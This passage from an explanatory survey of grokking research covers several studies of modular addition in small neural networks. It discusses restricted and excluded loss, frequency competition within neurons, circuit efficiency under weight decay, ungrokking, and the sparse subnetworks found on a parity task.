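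At the end of circuit formation, the Fourier part alone would give the right answer a probability of 93%. The full network still outputs 39, which is wrong, and its loss is higher than that of a uniform guess. In the next row, the Fourier part is unchanged and only the residue is smaller, but the network's answer is now correct and its loss is 80 times lower. Restricted loss corresponds to the last column.

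The memorizing and generalizing circuits favour the same answer on training pairs, so a network can replace one with the other while its training loss barely changes.

In the real run, unlike in the example, restricted loss continued to fall during cleanup, so the Fourier part was still growing while the residue disappeared. Both changes lowered the test loss, but the published curves do not show how much each contributed.

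Nanda and colleagues also measured accuracy with only the five key frequencies in the logits, and it improved before the full network's test accuracy did. This is supporting evidence because accuracy, unlike restricted loss, cannot improve merely because all the logits grow.

These measurements do not explain why the residue vanishes so quickly. On AXRP, Nanda offered several guesses and stressed that the paper had not tested them rigorously. The removal may speed itself up, because the gradient that maintains the memorized weights against weight decay weakens as the network relies on them less. Circuits in general may also form abruptly, since each part is of little use until the others are in place. Or the optimizer may be responsible, because AdamW averages and rescales recent gradients but applies weight decay separately, without averaging it over past steps.

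A commenter on the 2022 post proposed a toy version of the optimizer explanation, using a linear model with 101 weights. One hundred of the weights each store the answer to one training example, and the last implements a general rule. Ordinary gradient descent mostly changes the general weight, because that reduces the loss fastest. Adam changes all the weights at the same speed, so it fits the data mainly by memorizing, and weight decay was then supposed to pull the model towards the general rule. The commenter withdrew the argument in January 2023 because Adam's rescaling also equalizes the gradients that oppose weight decay, which leaves the general weight with no advantage under weight decay, and because the commenter's simulations showed no grokking.

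### Other seeds, data fractions and network sizes

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on the four networks they had trained from other random seeds, to check that the phases were not an accident of one run. All five runs finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied. In each of the four new runs, restricted loss fell before test loss, and the Gini coefficients rose slowly at first and then quickly during cleanup. (The caption to the loss curves refers to *train* loss instead of test loss, evidently by mistake, since training loss had already collapsed.) The published curves for these seeds do not include excluded loss, so the evidence that reliance on memorized answers declined gradually comes mostly from the main run.

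They also varied the amount of data and the modulus. Networks with less data memorized at about the same rate but took longer to generalize. The table adds the average number of training pairs per possible answer, calculated from the reported fractions.

| Modulus | Share of pairs in training set | Training pairs | Pairs per answer | Weight decay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 10–20% | 1,300–2,600 | 11–23 | 1 | no generalization in 40,000 epochs |
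| 113 | 30–50% | 3,800–6,400 | 34–57 | 1 | grokking |
| 113 | 60% or more | 7,700 or more | 68 or more | 1 | immediate generalization |
| 109 | 30% | 3,600 | 33 | 1 | grokking, as in the main run |
| 53 | 30% | 840 | 16 | 1 | never generalized |
| 53 | 30% | 840 | 16 | 5 | grokking |
| 401 | 5–10% | 8,000–16,000 | 20–40 | 1 | memorized, never generalized |
| 401 | 20% | 32,000 | 80 | 1 | immediate generalization |
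| 401 | 30% | 48,000 | 120 | 0.3 to 8 | immediate generalization |

For modulus 53, Nanda and colleagues speculate that memorizing only 840 answers takes so little weight that ordinary weight decay does not favour the general solution, while stronger decay does. They attribute the immediate generalization at modulus 401 to the much larger training set.

Training set size alone does not explain these results, however. With modulus 401, the network failed to generalize from 16,000 pairs, while with modulus 113 it generalized immediately from fewer than half as many. The number of training pairs per answer fits the results better. Every run with 68 or more generalized immediately, and every run with 23 or fewer failed unless it had stronger weight decay. This is still only a rough guide, because modulus 401 failed with 40 pairs per answer and modulus 113 grokked with 34. With modulus 401, grokking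 would be most likely to appear when training on between 10 and 20% of the pairs, but no run used a fraction in that range.

Grokking therefore occupies a fairly narrow band between permanent memorization and immediate generalization, and the three phases describe only the runs inside it.

Two-layer transformers grokked less cleanly. Their training showed slingshots, which appear as sudden spikes in the loss. In the one two-layer run for which Nanda and colleagues plotted excluded loss, it changed fairly smoothly before the network generalized, much as in the one-layer case. The finished networks were uneven, with test losses from about 10⁻⁶ to 0.065 across five seeds. (Their reported accuracy is inconsistent. One caption puts each of these networks above 99.95% on the test pairs, but another table gives an average of 99.6% over all pairs.)

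Nanda and Lieberum traced the slingshots partly to rounding. In single precision, the smallest nonzero loss the standard function can return for an example is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Once a network has memorized well enough, the loss on some training examples rounds to zero, and so do their gradients. Those examples in effect drop out of the training set, and the optimizer changes the weights without regard to them until the loss spikes. Computing the loss in double precision removed the spikes from the one-layer run, although rarer ones still occurred in training with small batches. Many one-layer networks grokked without slingshots, so the spikes are not necessary for grokking with weight decay.

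Grokking depended on limited data in other tasks too. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers to add five-digit numbers, continue repeated sequences and pick out the one large number in a list. When every training example was new, training and test loss coincided and the networks did not grok. When the training set was restricted to 700 additions, or to 512 examples of either other task, they did. Even with unrestricted data, the loss on addition dropped abruptly, once for each of the six digits of the answer. Sudden improvement and delayed improvement are therefore separate phenomena, and the delay requires a training set small enough to memorize.

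### Runs without weight decay, and with other penalties

Training without weight decay provides a control for excluded loss. If excluded loss rose in any network trained for long enough, its rise in the main run would be little evidence of circuit formation. In a typical run without weight decay, the network never grokked and excluded loss did not rise. Nanda and colleagues infer that the network never formed the Fourier circuit. The plot covers a single seed.

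The original paper contradicts itself on how weight decay affects the speed of grokking. One sentence in an appendix states that weaker decay makes grokking slower, but the average times it gives increase with weight decay: about 3,000 epochs for a weight decay of 0.3, between 5,000 and 10,000 for 1.0, and 20,000 for 3.0. The main text and the caption to the accompanying loss curves also state that weaker decay slows grokking. Most likely, someone swapped the times for 0.3 and 3.0 when writing the sentence. The code is public, so rerunning the experiment would settle the question, but until then these three times are not safe to cite.

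Networks can also grok with dropout instead of weight decay. All three seeds grokked at dropout probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, but the list of networks that generalized includes none at 0.8. The networks at 0.2 got 99.6% of test pairs right, but with small margins and test losses between 0.20 and 0.45. Two of the three at 0.5 had losses below 10⁻⁸. None of these networks had an embedding that was sparse in the Fourier basis. The sum of cosines explained 71 to 74% of the variance in the logits at 0.2 and 86 to 89% at 0.5. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the dropout networks needed longer training and that dropout favours redundancy. A list of key frequencies summarizes the algorithm less well for these networks, so restricted and excluded loss would be harder to interpret.

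The L1 penalty, on the absolute size of the weights, did not produce grokking at any strength tested (1, 10 and 100), with three seeds each. The comparison with weight decay is inexact because AdamW subtracts weight decay directly from the weights, whereas the L1 penalty was added to the loss, so the optimizer rescaled it along with the rest of the gradient. The failures may therefore be partly due to how the penalty was applied.

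### How firm the phase boundaries are

After the run, Nanda and colleagues placed the boundaries between phases where the curves bend, but they give no numerical rule. The curves change gradually, so a boundary such as epoch 9,400 is less exact than it looks. They had to place the later boundaries again for each new seed.

The phases also overlap. Nanda said on AXRP that the distinction between circuit formation and cleanup is "not perfectly pure", because restricted loss drops a good deal further during cleanup. The Fourier circuit was also still changing in other ways near the end of cleanup. The 2022 post mentions competition between frequencies 25 and 31 from epoch 12,000 to 14,000, and 31 is the embedding's sixth frequency, which the later layers hardly use.

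The memorized solution was already weakening during circuit formation. Excluded loss rose between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, which means the logits without the key frequencies predicted the training answers less and less well. Cleanup then removed the rest of the memorized solution much faster. Answering a comment on the post, Nanda said he thought the network dampens its memorizing weights while the general circuit grows, but that he had not looked closely enough to be confident.

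The 2022 post divided the same run differently, into memorization up to epoch 1,000, interpolation between the two solutions until 9,000, generalization from 8,000 to 12,000, removal of noise from 9,000 to 13,000, and then stability. It describes a sudden drop in restricted loss, with the drop in test loss following only slightly later. The 2023 paper instead emphasizes that the circuit forms well before grokking occurs.

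In both accounts, the circuit began to grow thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose, and the curves support this well. The accounts differ on how close to complete the circuit was when test loss began to fall. Restricted loss kept improving through cleanup, so the circuit was not finished when test loss began to fall. It had "formed" only in the sense that, isolated from the rest of the logits, it already did much better on unseen pairs than the whole network.

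The phases also don't show what happens to the weights. On AXRP, Nanda said he was not sure whether the network has separate parts for memorizing and generalizing, with the first shrinking as the second grows, or whether the general algorithm takes over the weights that had stored the memorized answers. Restricted and excluded loss can't distinguish these possibilities because both are computed from the logits, which would look the same in either case.

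## How the generalizing circuit grows while the training loss is flat

In the original experiment, the cosine waves that carry the answer grew smoothly for thousands of epochs while the training loss barely moved. Restricted and excluded loss measure this growth but don't explain it. Three preprints from 2026 try to derive it from the equations of training or reproduce it under stricter conditions. They mostly study networks with a hidden layer and no attention, which learn the same kind of waves as the original transformer and are easier to analyse. Their theory is strongest for the early growth from small weights, so the evidence about the plateau comes mainly from experiments.

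### Competition inside a single neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with 512 hidden neurons that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo p = 23. Each neuron has an input weight for every number and an output weight for every answer. It adds the input weights of a and b, applies an activation function such as ReLU, and multiplies the result by its output weights.

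After training on the full table of pairs, each neuron's input and output weights were cosine waves with a single frequency, w_k. The input weight for the number j was α·cos(w_k j + φ), and the output weight for the answer j was β·cos(w_k j + ψ). The magnitudes α and β set the heights of the waves, and the phases φ and ψ set where they peak. In every neuron, ψ was twice φ.

The doubling follows from trigonometry. If the activation function squares its input, the neuron produces a term proportional to cos(w_k(a+b) + 2φ). Multiplying it by the output wave gives a term proportional to cos(w_k(a+b−c) + 2φ − ψ). This term peaks at the right answer only if 2φ − ψ is zero. He et al. call this difference the misalignment, written here as D.

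At the start of training, a neuron's random weights are a mixture of all 11 frequencies available modulo 23. To explain why one survives, He and colleagues replace ReLU with squaring, train on the full table, and start from very small weights. As long as the weights stay small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, and the neurons and frequencies hardly affect one another. Each frequency in each neuron then follows its own three equations:

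dα/dt = 2p · α · β · cos D

dβ/dt = p · α² · cos D

dD/dt = −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin D

(He and colleagues print a minus sign before α²/β in the third equation. Their separate equations for the two phases give a plus sign, and so does the conservation law they derive from them.)

According to the first two equations, a wave grows when its input and output sides are aligned. The growth of each side depends on the size of the input wave, so growth accelerates. According to the third, the misalignment D shrinks towards zero, faster for larger waves. A wave that starts with D above 90° has a negative cos D, so it shrinks until D falls below 90°.

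The values below illustrate the competition between two frequencies in the same neuron. Both start with α and β equal to 1, in units of the common starting size, but frequency A starts 30° out of line and frequency B 90°. Time is in units of 1/(p × starting size). The values come from the equations, using the fact that α²β·sin D stays constant. The last column compares α²β, which sets the size of each wave's contribution to the logits.

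| Time | β of A | Misalignment of A | β of B | Misalignment of B | α²β of A divided by α²β of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 30° | 1.00 | 90° | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.29 | 9.5° | 1.11 | 39° | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.20 | 1.5° | 1.54 | 10° | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.3° | 2.1 | 3.7° | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | 14 | below 0.1° | 3.3 | 0.8° | about 80 |

Frequency B also aligns and keeps growing, but it falls behind because A accelerates earlier, and A's small early lead becomes enormous. In the equations, A diverges at time 0.64 and B at 0.75. Real weights leave the range where the equations hold before then.

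Waves that start larger also take off sooner. Multiplying α and β by some factor divides all the times by that factor, so B would take off before A if its waves started about a fifth larger than A's. A wave of the original size that starts 150° out of alignment first shrinks to 88% of its height and takes off at about 1.23, roughly twice as late as A.

He et al. prove that when all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate the neuron with high probability. They use simulations to show the effect of unequal sizes. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because each frequency's chance of dominating depends on its random initial size and phases.

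No single neuron computes the sum reliably, because its output also contains waves that depend on its own phase. These waves cancel only across neurons whose phases are spread around the circle. He et al. tested this with 128 neurons set by hand. When the phases covered the full circle and all 11 frequencies were present, the loss was 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. When the phases were confined to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from uniform guessing. When the phases covered the full circle but fewer frequencies were present, the average loss was 1.64 for one frequency, 0.60 for two, 0.029 for four and 3 × 10⁻⁸ for eight.

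### From small weights to grokking

The equations assume a complete table and an untrained network, but a network on the plateau has already memorized its training pairs. He and colleagues address this gap with a separate grokking run, which uses ReLU, 75% of the pairs and a weight decay of 2. When memorization ended at step 2,200, most of the tracked neurons already had one emerging frequency, with noise at the others. In the next stage, the leading frequency kept growing, weight decay removed the weaker ones, and test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, the loss gradient was so small that weight decay caused almost all of the change in the weights, and test accuracy rose slowly to 100%.

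This fits the finding from the transformer that two of the final frequencies were already visible as small peaks after 200 epochs. In the transformer, the sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation, but in the run of He and colleagues, the average weight norm kept rising during the first stage of generalization. Weight decay can therefore remove unwanted frequencies even while the average weight norm is rising.

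The run is a mild case of grokking. The network treats a + b and b + a identically, so memorizing one also gives it the answer to the other, and test accuracy had already reached about 70% by the end of memorization. The later improvement came only from test pairs whose reversed version was also missing from the training set, probably fewer than 40 pairs.

### The data statistics behind the first growth

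He and colleagues start by writing the weights as Fourier waves, which assumes that these are the right patterns to look for. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the waves from the training data. Expanding the gradient for small weights shows that the data enter it through a few conditional probabilities, which the paper calls probability signatures.

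Suppose the first number is a = 5. In a complete addition table, every second number b is then equally likely, and so is every answer c. These two signatures are flat, so the terms that depend on them drop out. The joint signature, which gives the probability of each combination of b and c, is not flat, because c is always b + 5. Written as a matrix, it shifts every entry by five places.

Shifting a wave by five places changes its phase but not its frequency. Mathematically, the Fourier waves are the common eigenvectors of all the shift matrices, so the leading part of the gradient never mixes frequencies, and each frequency grows or shrinks independently. Wang and colleagues applied the same reasoning to bitwise XOR on the numbers 0 to 63. They predicted that the weights would develop another set of patterns, the Hadamard basis, and the trained weights did.

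Their equations also include weight decay, which He and colleagues leave out of their theory. In a neuron, the wave for a given frequency has three parts, one for a, one for b and one for the answer. The growth of each part is proportional to the product of the other two, and weight decay shrinks each part in proportion to its own size. If all three are aligned and have the same size r, then

dr/dt = C · r² − λ · r

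where λ is the weight decay and C a constant set by the data and the activation function. The wave grows if r is above λ/C and dies out if it is below. More generally, a frequency survives if it would have taken off without weight decay before a deadline, and stronger decay makes the deadline earlier. Weight decay therefore has a filtering role as well as removing leftovers at the end.

Wang and colleagues tested the filter modulo 113, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the network learned all the training labels, including the random ones, but got no test pairs right. With weight decay λ = 0.0001, it got nearly all training and test pairs right. With λ = 0.0005, it still generalized but forgot the random labels, and with λ = 0.001 it failed to converge. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew had weights concentrated on one frequency.

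The theory also predicts that the activation function must have a quadratic term near zero, because that term multiplies a by b. Networks that used squaring, which has this term, generalized, while networks that used tanh, which lacks it, got few test pairs right. Networks that used ReLU also generalized, although the derivation does not cover ReLU because it has a kink at zero.

Other tests give the approximation limited support. The leading term pointed in nearly the same direction as the true gradient, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. In a small comparison modulo 7, about half of 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations predicted that frequency for 93% of those neurons. The sample is only about 25 neurons, and guessing would be right a third of the time because there are only three frequencies modulo 7. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the approximation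 stays valid throughout training.

Their analysis also explains why, early in training, the loss on randomly labelled examples falls faster than the loss on correctly labelled ones. Two different pairs that share a first number never have the same sum, but their random labels sometimes match, and each match lets a single change in the weights lower the loss on both examples. The first drop in training loss is therefore a poor guide to whether the network is finding the rule.

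Yuandong Tian's 2025 work on scaling laws for feature emergence describes a longer sequence. In He and colleagues' summary, training begins with lazy learning, where the hidden features barely change, then moves to independent feature learning and finally to interactive feature learning. The equations above best fit the middle stage, in which each neuron develops its feature independently of the others. He and colleagues see similar stages in their own grokking run.

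### A flat loss with changing features

A network that gets every training pair right can still have a substantial loss, because the loss also depends on confidence. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) use this in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* to ask whether a network can keep improving its hidden features, and start to generalize, while its training loss stays nearly constant well above zero.

Their main experiment used one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons and p = 31. Each run trained on a random 80% of the pairs (768) and tested on the other 193. Each optimizer update moved the weights by a fixed length, however small the gradient, and weight decay pulled them toward zero, so the weights could keep moving while the loss was flat.

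Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose the settings and the window, updates 4,500 to 12,000, on development runs. They fixed both before drawing the starting weights and data splits for 20 new runs, so that they could not pick a flat stretch after seeing the results. They recorded the training loss at every update and measured flatness as the highest loss in the window divided by the lowest, minus one.

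They also tracked two measures of the hidden neurons. The first, the Fourier fraction, is the share of the variance in the neurons' activations that depends only on a + b. It uses the same averaging over pairs with equal sums as restricted loss, but it covers all frequencies and is computed on the hidden layer instead of the logits. The second, the refit, fits a new linear output layer to the hidden activations on the training pairs alone. It tests whether the features could already support correct answers on unseen pairs with a different output layer.

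| Quantity | Over the fixed window, in the 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% at every update |
| Variation in training loss | 6.33 to 7.81% |
| Held-out accuracy | from 0 to between 91.7 and 98.4% |
| Fourier fraction | from about 0.02 to about 0.12 |
| Refit first records 90% held-out accuracy | update 6,500 |
| Network first reaches 90% held-out accuracy | updates 9,631 to 11,665 |

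The loss in the window was about 1.5, compared with 3.43 for uniform guessing among 31 answers. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% on the correct answer, enough to rank it first. The result is strong for this set-up because all 20 runs met the conditions on a window that nobody had adjusted to fit them. However, the window was chosen using held-out accuracy in the development runs, so the design shows that the effect is repeatable but not that it is typical. In every run, some training pairs also became wrong again for a while after the first fit, well before the window began.

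Other settings gave weaker support. For networks with two to five hidden layers, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used the loss alone to select a window around its peak in each run, rather than fixing one in advance. A run passed if most of the rise in held-out accuracy fell inside the window, the Fourier fraction grew, final held-out accuracy reached 99%, and the training pairs stayed correct at every logged point. At p = 31 with 40 runs per depth, 34 runs passed with two layers, 40 with three, 39 with four and 38 with five. The two-layer networks therefore missed the required minimum of 37. The recipe did not transfer unchanged to p = 23, to wider networks or to an ordinary normalized gradient, where no run passed. At p = 47 and 61, after more tuning, only 9 of 160 runs passed this test, although 155 passed a looser one that used windows chosen afterwards and did not require the training pairs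 to stay correct.

They also trained a one-block transformer, with a layout close to the original, on 20% of the pairs modulo 113. In all 10 runs, the training loss rose by a median of 33% while held-out accuracy climbed. This result depended on an added logit multiplier that shrank slowly during training. With the multiplier held constant, the loss fell as the network generalized, and none of nine runs passed. No two-block transformer passed either.

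Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that features can improve while the loss stays flat, but only for specially constructed starting weights. They do not show that training from random weights reaches such a state.

The comparison with the original grokking run is indirect, because that run used AdamW and its training loss was close to zero, not 1.5. In both runs, the loss on fitted examples leaves the hidden features largely undetermined, so a flat loss does not imply that the features have stopped changing.

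### Lottery tickets, random walks and parts that need each other

One older explanation for late generalization is that the network takes a random walk among solutions that fit the training data. Nanda and colleagues had already argued against this, and the equations above are further evidence against it. Once the starting weights are fixed, the equations are deterministic and move a neuron steadily towards one frequency. Randomness enters through the starting weights and the choice of training pairs.

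In a 2018 paper that Nanda and colleagues cite, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket idea, that some small subnetworks of a large random network happen to start out well placed for training. The account of He and colleagues is a specific version, in which the well-placed part is a frequency within a neuron instead of a subnetwork. It has the best support of the three ideas, because it predicts which frequency should win, and the simulations and the small test of Wang and colleagues mostly agree with it. That support comes from two-layer networks, but these papers don't test whether the same rule selects the transformer's five frequencies, and attention could change the competition.

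The third idea is Neel Nanda's guess that the parts of a circuit only become useful together. The equations partly support this. The input and output waves of a neuron amplify each other, so growth starts slowly and then accelerates. But the parts receive a useful push from the beginning, before the set is complete, in proportion to how much of them already exists. Weight decay does create a threshold, because a combination that is too small shrinks faster than it grows.

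### Consequences for restricted and excluded loss

Restricted loss falls gradually partly because each wave in the logits is the sum of many neurons' contributions. In the finished transformer, 44 neurons shared frequency 14. The equations of He and colleagues imply that neurons that start with different sizes and phases align at different times, so their sum rises more smoothly than any one of them. The loss falls as the waves strengthen and more frequencies appear, as it did in the test with hand-set neurons.

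The plateau probably slows the growth as well. The equations assume that the network still gets almost everything wrong, which makes the gradient large. After memorization, the errors on the training pairs are tiny, so the gradient that makes the waves grow is tiny too. That would stretch the explosive growth in the table over thousands of epochs.

Because frequencies compete, measures that track only the final frequencies can miss a wave that later dies out. The ideal Fourier solution shows how large the error can be. Suppose that at some checkpoint this solution has five waves, each with coefficient 4, and no memorized answers, and that the wave at frequency 52 later dies out.

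| Loss at the checkpoint | Based on all five frequencies | Based on the four that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | 0.0003 | about 0.09 |
| Excluded loss | 4.73 | 3.15 |

Restricted loss makes the circuit look about 300 times worse than it is, and excluded loss is low enough to suggest some memorization even though the network has memorized nothing.

How often this happens depends on the network. In the experiments of He and colleagues with 512 neurons and p = 23, frequencies lost the competition inside individual neurons, but each of the 11 survived in at least one neuron. The transformer has fewer neurons per frequency and ends with three to five frequencies out of 56, so more of them must lose in every neuron. In the original run, the error was probably modest, because the version of excluded loss that checks all 56 frequencies gave broadly similar curves.

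Frequencies can also be chosen without using the finished network or the held-out answers. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's one-block transformer, the final hidden state carried between 7 and 13 frequencies when the network reached 50% held-out accuracy. They kept the eight with the most energy on the training pairs. When restricted to those eight, the network's logits reached 50% about 700 updates before the full logits did. The restriction only removed memorized terms. The Fourier fraction avoids choosing frequencies by counting every wave in a + b, but it gives the same weight to activity that the output layer ignores.

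## Why the generalizing circuit displaces the memorizing one

Late in the plateau, the network gets every training pair right from memory while the Fourier waves keep growing. Their growth doesn't explain why the memorized answers disappear, since a network could keep both circuits with the same training accuracy. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that weight decay favours the generalizing circuit because it produces larger logits from the same amount of weight. Nanda and colleagues had already suggested that weight decay favours the general solution because it is simpler, and Varma and colleagues turned that idea into testable predictions.

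### Circuit efficiency

Even after a network gets every training example right, larger logits still lower the loss, so the loss pushes the weights up while weight decay pushes them down. Varma and colleagues write the two forces together as

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) · P²

Training minimizes cross-entropy plus a weight decay penalty, where P is the weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) and α is the strength of weight decay. It settles where the pressure from cross-entropy to increase the logits balances the pressure from weight decay to shrink the weights. A more efficient circuit, meaning one that produces more logit per unit of norm, settles at a larger size.

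Grokking requires one circuit that generalizes and another that fits the training data without generalizing. The generalizing circuit must be more efficient but slower to learn. The network therefore memorizes first, then shifts weight to the generalizing circuit because it is more efficient.

Varma and colleagues checked with a small simulation that these conditions are enough. They replaced each circuit with a fixed table of answers and let training adjust only its strength, w_G for the generalizing table and w_M for the memorizing one. On a training pair, both tables add their strength to the right answer's logit. On a test pair, the generalizing table still adds to the right answer, but the memorizing table adds to a wrong one. With 113 possible answers,

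training loss = ln[1 + 112 · e^−(w_G + w_M)]

test loss = ln[1 + (111 + e^(w_M)) · e^−(w_G)]

weight penalty = (α/2) · [P_G² · w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² · w_M^(2/κ)]

P_G and P_M are the norms at which the two circuits produce a logit of 1, so the more efficient circuit has the smaller norm. The exponent comes from the fact that multiplying every weight by c in a ReLU network with κ layers and no bias terms multiplies the output by c^κ.

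Each circuit's strength was the product of two factors that training adjusts separately, which made it possible to control the speed of learning. The gradient on each factor is proportional to the other factor, so a product that starts small grows slowly and then accelerates, as with the paired input and output waves of a neuron. One factor started at 0 in both circuits. The other started at 1 for the memorizing circuit and 0.005 for the generalizing one, so the memorizing strength grew about 40,000 times faster at first.

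The main simulation used P_G = 1, P_M = 2, κ = 1.2 and α = 0.005. The values below, calculated from the equations with these settings, show where training would settle with one circuit or with both.

| Circuits available | w_M | w_G | Training loss | Weight penalty | Sum of the two | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing only | 7.41 | 0 | 0.066 | 0.282 | 0.347 | 7.48 |
| Both | 0.98 | 7.83 | 0.017 | 0.087 | 0.103 | 0.044 |
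| Generalizing only | 0 | 8.74 | 0.018 | 0.093 | 0.110 | 0.018 |

Moving from the first row to the second lowers both the training loss and the penalty. Their sum falls throughout the move, so ordinary gradient descent can make the change without a random jump, even though training accuracy is already 100%.

The best solution with both circuits keeps the memorizing one at an eighth of the other's strength. Varma and colleagues prove a general version of this for circuits that give identical logits on the training data. If κ is below 2,

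w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2−κ))

With κ = 1.2 the exponent is 3, so a factor of 2 becomes a factor of 2³ = 8. When κ is below 2, the penalty grows faster than the strength, so spreading strength over several circuits incurs a smaller penalty than concentrating it in one. If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit gets all the strength.

In the simulation, the generalizing circuit was growing noticeably by step 2,500 and then replaced the memorizing one, while the total norm fell. When Varma and colleagues raised P_G to 4, making the generalizing circuit less efficient than the memorizing one, test loss never fell. When both circuits were learned equally fast, test loss fell with training loss, without a delay. The simulation shows that the three conditions are sufficient for grokking, but not that real networks meet them, because both circuits are built into it from the start.

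### The critical dataset size

When an example is added to the training set, a generalizing circuit already predicts its answer and can keep the same weights. A memorizing circuit usually doesn't, so it needs extra weight to store the example. The memorizing circuit's parameter norm, P_M, therefore rises with the training set size, D, while the generalizing circuit's parameter norm, P_G, stays the same.

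For a handful of examples, memorizing should require a smaller parameter norm than generalizing. As the dataset size D grows, the norm required for memorizing, P_M, must eventually exceed the norm required for generalizing, P_G, unless the task has too few possible inputs. Varma and colleagues call the crossing point the critical dataset size. The network can grok only above this size, where weight decay favours the generalizing circuit. With less data, weight decay favours memorization, and further training won't help.

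The formula for w_G / w_M does not include the strength of weight decay, α, so the critical size should not depend on α, although the time to reach the balance might.

How sharply a network switches between circuits near the critical size depends on κ. If memorizing needs 25% more norm than generalizing, the generalizing circuit ends up about twice as strong when κ is 1.2, but about 55 times as strong when κ is 1.8. Near the critical size, the theory therefore allows either a mix of the two circuits or dominance by one, and it doesn't predict which will occur in a real network.

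### Four predictions and their tests

Varma and colleagues tested the account on the original experiment's task, addition modulo 113, using a one-layer transformer of the same size.

Varma et al. (2023) measured efficiency by training networks that contain only one circuit. To get networks that only memorize, they gave the training pairs random answers, which no rule can predict. To get networks that only generalize, they used large training sets and kept the networks in which the cosine waves of the Fourier algorithm made up more than 95% of the norm of the logits. They then varied the weight decay, the random seed and the size of the training set. For a fixed correct logit, the parameter norm of the memorizing networks rose with the size of the training set, while that of the generalizing networks did not, as predicted. However, results varied widely across seeds, and some memorizing networks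 were more efficient than some generalizing ones. Random answers may also overstate the parameter norm needed to memorize real sums, because a network can store a + b and b + a as one answer.

The account also implies that grokking can be reversed, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued training on a small subset, using seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs with ten seeds each. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. This is stronger evidence than the efficiency measurements because removing examples, without adding new ones, made the networks lose a rule they had already learned. That is hard to explain if training preserves the general solution once a network has learned it.

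A third prediction was that the strength of weight decay should not affect the subset size at which this happens. Final test accuracy dropped sharply at the same subset size for every strength tested. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks in modular arithmetic and permutations, and the drop did not depend on weight decay in most of them.

In the fourth test, Varma and colleagues looked for semi-grokking, a delayed rise to partial test accuracy in networks trained near the critical dataset size. The theory permits this but doesn't require it. They ran ten seeds at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking, including one that levelled off at 83%, and many others paused partway. In a run on 1,532 pairs that they chose as an illustration, test accuracy reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there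 for 10 million more, and then rose to 100%. Six of 200 is a small fraction, but the random seed shifts each network's critical size, so few runs could land exactly on it.

Given these times, some earlier runs that failed to generalize may have been too short. Nanda and colleagues saw no generalization when training on 10 to 20% of the pairs, but they stopped after 40,000 epochs. The run on 1,532 pairs, or 12% of the total, generalized after 18 million epochs. Nanda and colleagues' networks for modulus 53 grokked with a weight decay of 5 but not 1. This seems to contradict the claim that the critical dataset size does not depend on weight decay, unless the networks with weaker decay were only slower to generalize.

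The critical size also depends on the weights a network starts with. Networks trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to end at roughly 70% test accuracy, while networks that had already grokked kept about 70% with 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, both groups would have needed the same number of pairs. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an "oversimplified concept", since the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

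### Sparse and dense subnetworks

Varma and colleagues compared the parameter norms of whole networks, without locating the two circuits in the weights. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) located them for a simpler problem, which Barak and colleagues had studied, in a workshop paper titled *A Tale of Two Circuits*. Each input had 40 signs, and the label was the product of a hidden set of three. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons five times, each time on 1,000 examples with weight decay.

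To find the part of the network in use, Merrill and colleagues ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. The active subnetwork is the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that gives the same prediction as the full network on every input. This subnetwork was large early in training and shrank by orders of magnitude when test accuracy jumped. The final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

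They then followed those few neurons back through training, along with the remaining neurons and a random group of the same size as the first. All three groups had similar average norms until shortly before the jump, when the norms of the few neurons began to grow rapidly. The remaining neurons shrank, and the predictions they made alone agreed less and less with those of the full network. Neurons that had been important during memorization grew a little and then died out.

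Three signs have 2³ = 8 combinations, so eight neurons can each detect one, and Merrill and colleagues found a construction that needs only six. From the size of the final subnetwork, they infer that the networks use something similar, though they did not reverse-engineer the weights. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the runs found it, so training doesn't necessarily reach the smallest solution.

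Neel Nanda had been unsure whether the memorizing and generalizing circuits occupy separate parts of a network, but for sparse parity they mostly do. Selective growth also fits the efficiency account, in which norm moves from one circuit to the other, although Merrill and colleagues did not measure how much output each subnetwork produces from its weights.

A separate experiment with a two-layer transformer suggests that the dense subnetwork does more than memorize. Before the transformer grokked modular addition, its test accuracy was above chance and matched the share of test pairs whose reversed version was in the training set, so it had learned that order doesn't matter before it learned to add. On division, where order does matter, test accuracy stayed near zero until grokking.

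### Model size and learning speed

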